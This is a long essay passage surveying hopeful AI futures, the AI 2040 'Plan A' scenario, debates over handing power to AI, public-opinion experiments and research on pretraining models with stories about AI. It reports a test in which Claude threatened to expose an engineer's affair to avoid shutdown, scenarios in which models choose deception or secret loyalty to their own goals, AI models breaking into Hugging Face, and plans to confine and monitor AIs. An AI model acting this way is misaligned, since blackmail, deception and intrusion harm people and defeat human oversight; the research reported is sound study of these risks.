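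The best reply is that general models overtook specialised ones. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was worse than specialised programs at many of the tasks researchers tested, so a laboratory with a list of specific goals would have had little reason to pay for it. Its successors overtook specialised programs in translation, coding and much else. In October 2026 Altman said on *Cheeky Pint* that OpenAI's models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, that people had missed for some 20 years. He also said they had solved hard mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes.

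This is a better argument for general methods than for AGI as a goal, since a laboratory could train general models and still choose specific aims and tests for them. The people who run the laboratories have also become less enthusiastic about the term. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it had attracted too much hype, and Lockwood, who keeps a list of AGI forecasts, cites a CNBC headline in which Altman calls it "not a super useful term". Neither leader's company visibly changed its research after these remarks. Both kept training larger general models, which suggests that belief in scale was directing the work and that the term AGI mattered less than its critics feared.

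## Positive AI futures written to change the course, 2022–2026

Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg each described a future that their own company would help to build. Since 2022 other people, most of them at non-profit institutes or writing on their own blogs, have published hopeful futures to change what companies and governments do with AI. Most have no AI model to sell and no authority over anyone who builds one, so they depend on persuasion.

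### Why hope might be useful

People agree about disasters more easily than about good futures. Extinction and permanent dictatorship are bad on almost any view of ethics, whereas almost any detailed picture of a good life will put somebody off. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the forum of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), gives this as the reason writers on AI have paid so little attention to which futures to aim for. It argues that these goals are still worth working out, because ruling out the catastrophes still leaves an enormous number of possible futures, many of them mediocre.

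A goal also lets planners work backwards to the steps it requires. If people want poor litigants to have AI lawyers as good as those of rich litigants, somebody has to pay for the poor litigants' computing power. That would probably be a legislature, which campaigners could start lobbying now. Preventing AI from killing everyone is more important, but that goal doesn't help planners decide what to do about courts.

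Hope may also keep people engaged. In October 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made this case to researchers in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025). They cite a survey of 232 scientists in which those more concerned than excited about generative AI in daily life outnumbered the rest by nearly three to one. They fear that scientists who see AI as a lost cause will leave its direction to others. They point to uses worth extending, such as translation for African and sign languages and software that helps officials take in the views of many constituents. They ask scientists to push for reform of the industry, document harmful uses, use AI for the communities they serve, and prepare universities and other institutions for its effects.

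The survey measured mood, though, and does not show that gloomy scientists do less about AI. Fear has also moved people to act, and was part of why three of the leading AI companies were founded. The appeal itself does not seem to have led to any grant or project.

History gives more support to an argument in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has many readers in the AI industry. Borrowing from the economist Milton Friedman, Alexander argues that real political change happens in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what happens next. Kennedy chose the Moon partly because engineers had already studied how to get there, and NASA had studies ready when the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up. In both cases, however, the planners already worked for the agency that would carry out the plan.

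### Contests and courses

In 2022, the year before it organised the letter asking for a pause, the Future of Life Institute ran a contest offering up to $100,000 in prizes for believable worlds set in 2045. The rules required that AGI had existed for at least five years, that the United States, the European Union and China were in an uneasy balance, and that no major war or other global catastrophe had happened. Contestants wrote a timeline from 2022, stories about a day in someone's life, and answers to questions such as how their world had kept AGI under control.

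In *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, the Future of Life Institute says it hoped these worlds would inspire real projects. It later ran a screenwriting competition, a hackathon, a podcast and a worldbuilding course, and in August 2025 it published *Tomorrow's AI*, a set of 13 interactive scenarios, some good and some bad. The institute credits *Star Trek* with sparking real inventions, but it names no law, product or research programme that began with a contestant's world.

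The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to prepare people for nanotechnology, published *AI Pathways* the same month. It describes two futures. In one, developers build "Tool AI", advanced systems that stay under human control and speed up science without replacing people. The other takes its name, d/acc, from an essay by Vitalik Buterin.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto for building everything faster. Buterin agreed that technology has mostly been good for people but thought the order in which inventions arrive matters a great deal, because some make it easier to attack and others make it easier to defend. Small countries and communities can live as they like where defence is easy, but where attack is easy, people need a strong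 ruler to keep them safe, or they live under whoever strikes first.

He therefore wanted to speed up defensive technology in particular, such as better air filtering, early detection of new diseases, software that is hard to break into, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. The "d" in d/acc stands for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic". In January 2025 he proposed an emergency fallback. Makers of large AI chips would build them to need fresh permission every week from several international bodies, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

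Buterin's vision has had a small but traceable effect. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a London company that helps people start companies, opened a programme for founders of defensive technology and called it "def/acc", after his idea. Many of the technologies had supporters before he gave them a common name, so, as with membrane technology, it is hard to tell how much the label added.

The main difficulty is telling defence from attack. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the thief who wants to get in, and who gains more depends on who uses it first.

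### Aiming for a place or for a way of choosing

The 2026 survey distinguishes visions that specify a destination from those that specify a "generator", meaning conditions or a process that should lead to good outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. One destination is a "cosmic bargain", in which humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from far more capable AIs and lives well within it. One generator is liberal pluralism, in which groups pursue their own ideas of a good life and anyone may leave. People who favour a destination must think they know what to aim for, or can find out in time, whereas those who favour a generator want to guard against being wrong about that.

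Viatopia, a term from the philosopher William MacAskill, falls on the generator side. It means a state of society from which people could still reach a nearly ideal future without having decided yet what that future is. MacAskill argues that people a century ago were sure of moral views that now seem monstrous, so a generation that fixed its values for good would probably make some terrible mistakes permanent. It should instead keep its options open and avoid catastrophe while people, perhaps with AI's help, think further. The idea is attractive because people who disagree about the final goal can still agree on this intermediate one.

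But *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that this is circular. To make the way station safe, people would probably have to decide the very questions they were supposed to postpone, such as who governs AI and who may settle space, and such decisions are hard to reverse. Somebody would also have to decide when the thinking was finished.

The survey's most useful finding is that most positive visions describe a stable and pleasant world but skip the years before it, when AI is improving quickly, the institutions to manage it do not exist yet, and it is unsettled who will hold power. Abundance might eventually make conflict pointless, but rivals who expect it have a reason to seize what they can before it arrives. The survey is one person's reading of a scattered literature and gives no count, but the company essays fit the finding well, since they devote far more space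 to cured diseases than to who will govern whom. The survey also finds that better tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking that others keep their word would help almost every vision.

### Plan A

The most detailed attempt to fill this gap is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and five colleagues published on 9 July 2026. Their earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast, but they call the new scenario, Plan A, "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In their launch post, also titled *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), they add that they think it is plausible enough to aim for. They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict that the consequences they describe would follow if governments did.

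Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a story because they think most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to imagine in detail how they would succeed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he admired the way armed forces test their plans in war games. In a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, an officer playing the American side attacked from the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. His colleagues dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming, but the Americans did know and attacked from the north.

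The story begins with the race still on. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and the winner has five options:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races on as fast as possible |
| C | Slows by a few months, using up part of its lead over China |
| B | Slows a little and also holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or even missile strikes |
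| A | Makes a deal with China under which both advance slowly and check on each other |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut development down |

In the scenario, the two countries make the Plan A deal in 2029. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten explains that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can put inspectors in the factories and have every new chip sent to a licensed site. They find older chips through sales records and the large amounts of electricity that data centres use. The planners estimate that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The equipment to monitor the sites does not exist yet, but the planners think engineers could have it ready in a year or two.

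There are two kinds of data centre. Some only answer customers' requests. These stay as private as they are now, but the connections between their chips are too slow for training a large model. In the others, companies train models and do research, and they publish everything they do there. Anyone can then see whether a company is breaking the rules. Companies in other countries can also copy the methods and catch up, which the planners want because they fear a monopoly almost as much as losing control of AI.

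Publishing everything would not help if the deal collapsed after years of building. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much makes it nine or ten times as fast. If the last step to superintelligence would have taken a year when the deal began, it would take about six weeks with a hundred times the computing power. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each government holds switches that can destroy the new data centres in both countries. For people who distrust switches, Kokotajlo has a cruder version in which the United States builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each could easily seize the other's.

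From the early 2030s both countries raise a common limit on how capable AI may be. In the middle of the decade they stop raising it, at roughly the level of the best human experts. These AIs may not be trustworthy, so their operators rely on confinement. The network links out of the buildings that house them are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do. Billions of copies work on medicine, the economy, and above all making AI safe.

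The economy then grows so fast that governments limit it to about one doubling a year. As AI takes over office work, the American government pays every citizen a dividend, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend grows eightfold each year, far faster than the economy is allowed to, because the planners tie it to the output of computing power. This part of the plan looks most like the company essays, and Alexander calls it the authors' "pleasant fantasy".

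The planners also worry about going too slowly. Arms control treaties rarely last more than a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government could secretly train a dangerous model on the missing 1.5% of chips, though the planners think this would take more than a decade. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a group with ordinary university equipment could eventually do what now needs a data centre the size of a town. The planners therefore aim to finish by about 2040, when people would trust AI enough to build superintelligence.

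### What Plan A has changed so far

The clearest effect is on grants. Alexander, who helped with the text, wrote when it came out that he had recently recommended funding for organisations building the monitoring technology, though he did not say how much. He already knew the plan from drafts, so he probably used it to decide what to look for.

Other claims of the scenario's influence are weaker. Kokotajlo was encouraged when, soon after publication, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking that governments be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. He did not say that Plan A had caused either. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month, which explains the letter better. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare and runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, reported that the break-in also led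 Kokotajlo to raise the chance he gave of the United States following Plan A from 15% to 18%, and to cut the chance of Plan D from 30% to 20%. Frazier promised to assign the scenario to his students. Nobody has shown that it led to a bill, an official meeting or a government programme.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an old and simple idea, an arms control deal, with an attempt to work out the details. Officials are unlikely to read most of those details, which are what Plan A adds to the idea. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* was written because its writer thought the original was so long and inaccessible that some of the people who ought to read it would not.

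### Popper and the blueprint

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case against such plans in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), written in exile during the war against Hitler. He contrasted "Utopian engineering", in which rulers choose an ideal society and rebuild everything to match it, with "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers attack the worst evils one at a time. He argued that reason cannot settle which ideal is best, so those building one end up suppressing those who want another. The work also takes so long that the next generation may not want the result. And when rulers change everything at once, they cannot tell which change did the harm, so they do not learn from their mistakes.

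Supporters of viatopia can largely agree with Popper, since they refuse to name an ideal. Liberal pluralists can too, but the right to leave is worth little unless some authority can stop a powerful group from keeping people in, and nobody can leave that authority. Buterin's list of defensive technologies is piecemeal in almost Popper's sense.

Plan A is harder to place in Popper's terms. It aims to prevent particular evils, publishes the research and keeps a means of undoing the build-up. But it also puts the world's supply of AI chips under two governments and, in Alexander's account, confines the fastest economic growth to closely watched zones. Other countries get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, and take part as what he calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers. He does not think their consent is strictly necessary, because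 they could not do much with AI anyway.

The best reply is that the alternative is also coercive. If a few companies race to superintelligence, everyone else has to live with the result without even a seat as an observer. Alexander presents Plan A as a minimum standard, so anyone who proposes a data-centre ban or lighter regulation has to explain where it leads and whether that is better. That is a fair demand, but it favours anyone who has written a detailed story. Popper's reformers would have none to offer, because they expect to learn as they go.

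### Would the United States and China cooperate?

The scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions while every other country behaves realistically. An Astral Codex Ten reader called this premise "so fantastic" that smaller problems with the plan hardly mattered, and asked which president could possibly make such a deal.

The authors think China's agreement is plausible because it shares some of the worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946 but refused Baruch's plan, which would have exposed Soviet secrets first. Under Plan A, both sides would open their data centres at the same time, and China would see American methods. Beijing therefore seems more likely to agree, but Washington seems less likely to, because it would be giving away a lead of about six months that many of its officials regard as vital.

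Kokotajlo has accepted the criticism that the story should have had serious American regulation before the treaty, since voters want it for its own sake and a working system at home would make a deal easier. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the group strengthens the idea of a race with China by writing about it so much. He thinks it would be better to deny that anyone can win a race if the winner loses control of the AI. Kokotajlo replied that the group was starting from Washington's existing views, but allowed that Ngo might be right.

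If China refused, the United States would be left with the other options, and the hopeful writers disagree about those. Alexander would keep Plan C open, in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can and use the lead for safety work. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin replies that this is much the same as an openly domineering plan that one American technology entrepreneur had posted online, because in both, people decide that they are the good ones and should therefore build the dangerous thing first. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument, but it fits the record of OpenAI, whose founders reasoned the same way about Google.

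### Handover

Plan A ends around 2040, when researchers are very sure that the AIs share human aims and people give them the final say over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and parliaments still make policy, but if someone attempts a coup or orders a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. The argument is that by then the greatest remaining danger comes from people, who break treaties and start wars.

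Alexander went further in a later essay, "Against Against Handover", which described five versions of handover. Parekh lists them as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". In the last, people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned would simply ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), published on 11 November, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo objects to rule by a benevolent AI. Someone building AI at a large company had told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived. She asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would consent. She suspects that the people offering this future have compared it only with extinction, which makes almost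 anything look good.

The two sides disagree about both facts and values. Alexander's case depends on verifying an AI's aims, which nobody can do now. If people could, his limited version would be close to an independent court with the power to block a president. But people can replace judges, amend constitutions and, as a last resort, ignore a court. Popper thought the chief merit of democracy was that it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. An AI that controls the missiles and that nobody can dismiss would not meet that standard, however well it behaved.

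Others would object even if the AI governed perfectly. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), the writer Jack Despain Zhou reacts against comfortable futures, including Amodei's, in which AI does everything essential and people enjoy the results. Some of the visions in the 2026 survey rest on the same belief, that making one's own decisions is part of living well. Their supporters would build tools that help people think rather than agents that act for them, much as in *AI Pathways*.

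Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, argues in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 4 December, that most AI companies reject handover but have nothing better. He thinks the alternatives he has seen are either worse or would soon fall apart, except for not building superintelligence at all. He discusses a proposal from Boaz Barak of OpenAI to use trusted AIs to keep watch on the others. Barak thinks that people would lose control on the present course, and he does not know how to impose the limit on speed that his proposal needs.

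The argument reached the heads of the companies within two weeks. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies were attacking a view they thought common inside Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a handover of society, and Altman against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He also said that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as both remarks are quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

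Amodei's denial that he favours AI handover is the most visible effect that any of these hopeful futures has had, though it is only a statement. It came in response to people attacking one of those futures. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so its rivals had a reason to press the charge and Amodei had a reason to deny it. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. The closest thing to contrary evidence was a 2023 company slide about a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds support for handover in Amodei's essays and more open support in statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites Teslo's estimate, based on her impression and not a poll, that 30–40% of people who work on AI safety favour handover.

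Something like handover can happen without anyone choosing it. Claude already writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, and a company could keep every promise about democracy and still end up with no staff able to check what its AI is doing. Amodei has said AI's work on improving itself may need limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated.

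## What visions do to the public and to AI models

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. Unlike the people who argued over handover, the students didn't think about the future of AI for a living, and none studied science or technology or worked in IT. Half gave their interviews in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT came out.

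### What students could imagine

Vicsek and Pinter asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student actually expected. Someone can imagine a robot uprising in detail without expecting it to happen.

Students easily imagined bad futures because they could borrow plots from films. They described wars between people and robots, machine dictatorships, and a world with nothing left for people to do. One student, asked for a distant bad future, answered "Like the Matrix!" About a third used a film as shorthand, and 50 of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up anyway.

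The good futures that students imagined were vague. Students hoped for better health care and schools, or for robots that would cook and clean, and these futures mostly resembled the present with fewer chores. They could name hardly any hopeful films. One of the few was *Elysium*, in which only the rich live comfortably, on a space station, while everyone else stays on a ruined Earth.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. The interviews fit that explanation but can't establish it. Several students pointed out that stories need conflict, and a disaster may be easier to describe than a good life, whatever films people have seen. Interviews about a technology that filmmakers have ignored would help test the explanation.

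The students expected much milder outcomes than the ones they could imagine. Most thought that films exaggerated real problems. They put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, and thought helpful household machines far more likely. A few found the films so gloomy that they became more hopeful about AI in response. Students in the later interviews relied less on films, since many had used a chatbot, and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs.

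Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who cannot picture a better future cannot work towards one. People often write positive visions for the same reason. But the study covered 60 students in one city, who cannot represent the public, and it did not track what the students did afterwards.

### Frightening headlines

Researchers can test how accounts of AI affect people's opinions by showing different accounts to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in the United States and Britain in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about harms that AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten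 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

The headlines about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

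The studies mainly tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign of it. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this result did not appear in the third. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than a catastrophe.

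Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI and, in the second study, whether they supported policies to govern it. Those answers would be better evidence of the influence of visions than ratings of danger are, but the main text of their article reports only the results on beliefs.

In two studies described in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans who read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters were significantly more likely to want a complete stop to AI development. Support for a stop was already common in one control group, at 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats. The participants read about things campaigns were accused of doing already, so the studies are weak evidence about the effects of visions of the future.

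Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits what Hoes and Gilardi found, though Trippenbach works for an advocacy group that was testing its own kind of message.

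Researchers have paid less attention to hopeful accounts, and the ones they have tested often promise several good things at once. In *Behavioral science of voting in hypothetical utopia and dystopia scenarios*, for example, 1,109 people recruited mainly through Finnish colleges imagined their country five years in the future. In the good version, AI had taken over most routine work. The economy was also booming, seeing a doctor was free and the working day was six and a half hours long. Because the scenario combined these changes, people's reactions to it don't show how they feel about the AI in particular.

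### Gains, losses and a Dutch power station

Psychologists have compared messages about gains and losses since at least 1981, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group got the same choice described in deaths. Either 400 people would certainly die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would. In that group, 22% chose the certain option.

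In 2006, Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled 165 comparisons, covering about 50,000 participants, and found that messages about losses were not generally more persuasive than messages about gains. Messages about gains did slightly better at encouraging habits that prevent disease.

Little of this carries over to AI. Those studies compared two descriptions of the same choice, whereas hopeful and frightening accounts of AI describe different outcomes. Health messages also ask people to do something that benefits them directly, while someone who supports an AI treaty benefits only if governments agree to one.

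In *Narrative influence on support of a public policy*, de Lint, Roßmann and Vostroknutov (2024) asked Dutch participants which arguments about nuclear energy they found convincing, then wrote two stories of about 300 words each around those arguments. Both stories described a bleak future for a Netherlands without enough clean energy, one caused by climate change and the other by dependence on foreign suppliers. Participants then decided how much real money to put into a common pot, which stood for taxes to build a nuclear plant that would make everyone's electricity cheaper. Those who had first read one of the stories contributed 18% more than those who had read neither.

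The groups took part at different times, so news events might explain part of the difference. To check, De Lint and colleagues ran a second control group after the readers. By then the Dutch government had approved new nuclear plants, but the readers had still contributed more than either control group.

These stories were frightening, but they made people more willing to build something, because the danger came from not having it. With AI, fear of China and fear of losing control push people in opposite directions, so a message that only frightens them may have either effect, depending on what they think would remove the danger.

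### From opinions to decisions

None of these experiments shows whether people who changed their minds later voted differently, gave money to a campaign or wrote to a politician. The effect of a few headlines may also fade within days, or disappear when people hear the other side. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of attendees of a Harvard book talk, measured how seriously they took the danger before and after the talk, but not what they did about it. It also had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical.

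Public opinion may not be what is holding back regulation. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 71% of Americans surveyed in 2023 supported government regulation that slows AI development. About 49% thought AI was developing too fast, and only 2.5% thought it was too slow. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to slow AI development. Apollo similarly went ahead although most Americans said it was not worth the cost. Agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and few voters choose a candidate based on AI policy.

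Hopeful visions do not necessarily weaken support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) compares people who see AI mainly as a risk with those who see it mainly as an opportunity. Views on regulation were more closely tied to politics among people who saw risk, while those who saw opportunity tended to judge whether existing policy was adequate. The study was observational, so it cannot show what would happen if a hopeful account moved someone from one group to the other.

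None of these experiments tested the officials and company heads who make most of the decisions about AI. They may react differently from the public because they hear many competing accounts and have careers and budgets at stake.

### Training models on stories about AI

Stories about AI also reach the models themselves. In a stage called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. This text includes film plots, research papers about deceptive AI and scenarios such as *AI 2027*. In post-training, developers then teach the model to act as a helpful assistant. If a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what AIs usually do in its pretraining text, stories about treacherous AIs could help make it treacherous. This would be a self-fulfilling prophecy like those Merton described, except that no person would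 have to believe it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, making it far smaller than the leading commercial models. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first model trained on ordinary text, and the second on ordinary text with nearly everything about AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents, written by other AI models, about an AI facing a serious choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

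The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one of the two, the AI was misaligned, meaning that it deceived people, sought power or otherwise worked against those it was supposed to serve. In a scenario based on a passage of *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor had to choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action.

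| Text about AI | Scenarios the extra documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than the others, and it extended to scenarios they did not cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had only a small effect, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of such stories. They had no effect on scenarios they did not cover.

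Post-training consisted of about two million practice conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of a behaviour it has seen clearly. But when they added the text about badly behaved AI only in the last tenth of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time before post-training and 42% afterwards, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. According to a forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further harmless training made models drift back towards their earlier tendencies.

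Public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, had much less effect than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suspect that too much of a novel's text is plot and scenery. The documents also had an advantage because the researchers wrote them to match the test scenarios. The tests measured which of two answers a small model was inclined to pick, which may differ from what a more capable model would do with real tools.

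### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Some readers told Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, that its scenarios might teach AIs to misbehave. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, arguing mainly that post-training matters much more than pretraining, since Claude does not behave like the Terminator despite being trained on text about it. The group also argued that one more story adds very little to the training data, that developers could leave such text out, and that if bad stories did harm, good ones should help.

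Experimental evidence supports the group's view that a single story has little influence. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of documents in which AI behaves badly during the main stage of pretraining. This raised the share of misaligned choices by six percentage points at most. If a scenario the length of a short novel has 50,000 tokens, a writer would need to publish 100,000 of them to match that amount of text. A famous scenario gets copied and discussed, but not on anything like that scale. The group's claim that post-training matters much more is harder to assess, because later experiments have given mixed results.

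### Contrary results and a company that uses the idea

Tice and colleagues' result did not hold up well in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). OpenAI used a much more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the same documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all the copies to reason on mathematics and programming problems, leaving out safety training so that it would not hide any effect of the documents.

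On the original scenarios the copies came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the untouched copy, and on one test the copy that had read about bad AI did best. On tasks where the model had to act for itself, there was no significant difference on average. The researchers suggest that reading about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent in a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster later. They also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

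Anthropic got better results and now uses the method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a failure in the Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, an AI reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers concluded that post-training had mostly covered ordinary chat, so the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected a fictional AI to do. Claude misbehaved more in such tests when the AI had a different name, which supports this explanation.

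They therefore had an AI write documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and stories about AIs that follow it. The stories described the character's reasoning as well as its actions. Many were about difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in other runs the improvement survived later training.

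Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the stories need to show this kind of reasoning, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work. They also found a more efficient method than stories. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user on an ethical problem worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of close imitations of the tests.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when the method breaks down. They trained one version of a model that chooses ships for trading runs on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-trade charter, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who seek profit. Both versions then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit always favored the same ship, so the examples could not teach the model which of the two to care about.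 When the two later conflicted, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, so its motive came from those documents.

After the researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change. The documents also had a weak effect on compliance with rules that the practice examples left out, raising it from 19% to 53% in the largest model, which had 110 billion parameters.

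These results can be reconciled. Documents about good behaviour seem to help when later training supports them or leaves a gap for them to fill, as at Anthropic, and to lose their influence after even a little training that contradicts them. They are therefore a supplement to post-training. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, from the group behind the original study, concedes that the method is not a "one-size-fits-all solution". Baines and colleagues note that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies, which do not publish theirs in full.

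Anthropic has applied these techniques to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, alongside other changes to its safety training, so outsiders cannot tell how much the stories contributed. None of these studies measured whether the books, films and essays people happen to produce change how a leading commercial model behaves. The stories Anthropic found useful were written by a model on the company's instructions, and they showed an AI living by principles the company had chosen.

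## The risk that a few visions crowd out the rest

Anthropic's staff chose the principles behind the stories that now help train Claude, and a small number of people at a few other companies make similar choices about AI systems that hundreds of millions of people use. This makes capture possible, in which a few actors' vision sets the agenda of a field or a government to their advantage and rival visions are no longer considered. A vision can be popular without this happening. Many Americans enjoyed the vision of spaceflight, but they could still argue for spending the money on schools, and often did.

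Economists use the word "capture" more narrowly. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because a few firms gain a lot from a favourable rule while millions of customers each lose a little. The law professor James Kwak later argued that ideas can win over regulators without a bribe or job offer. In his account, American financial regulators before the crash of 2008 shared the bankers' view of markets partly because they admired bankers and moved in the same social circles. Capture by a shared vision would work the way Kwak describes, and it is hard to prove because a captured official behaves much like one persuaded by a good argument.

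### From computing power to inevitability

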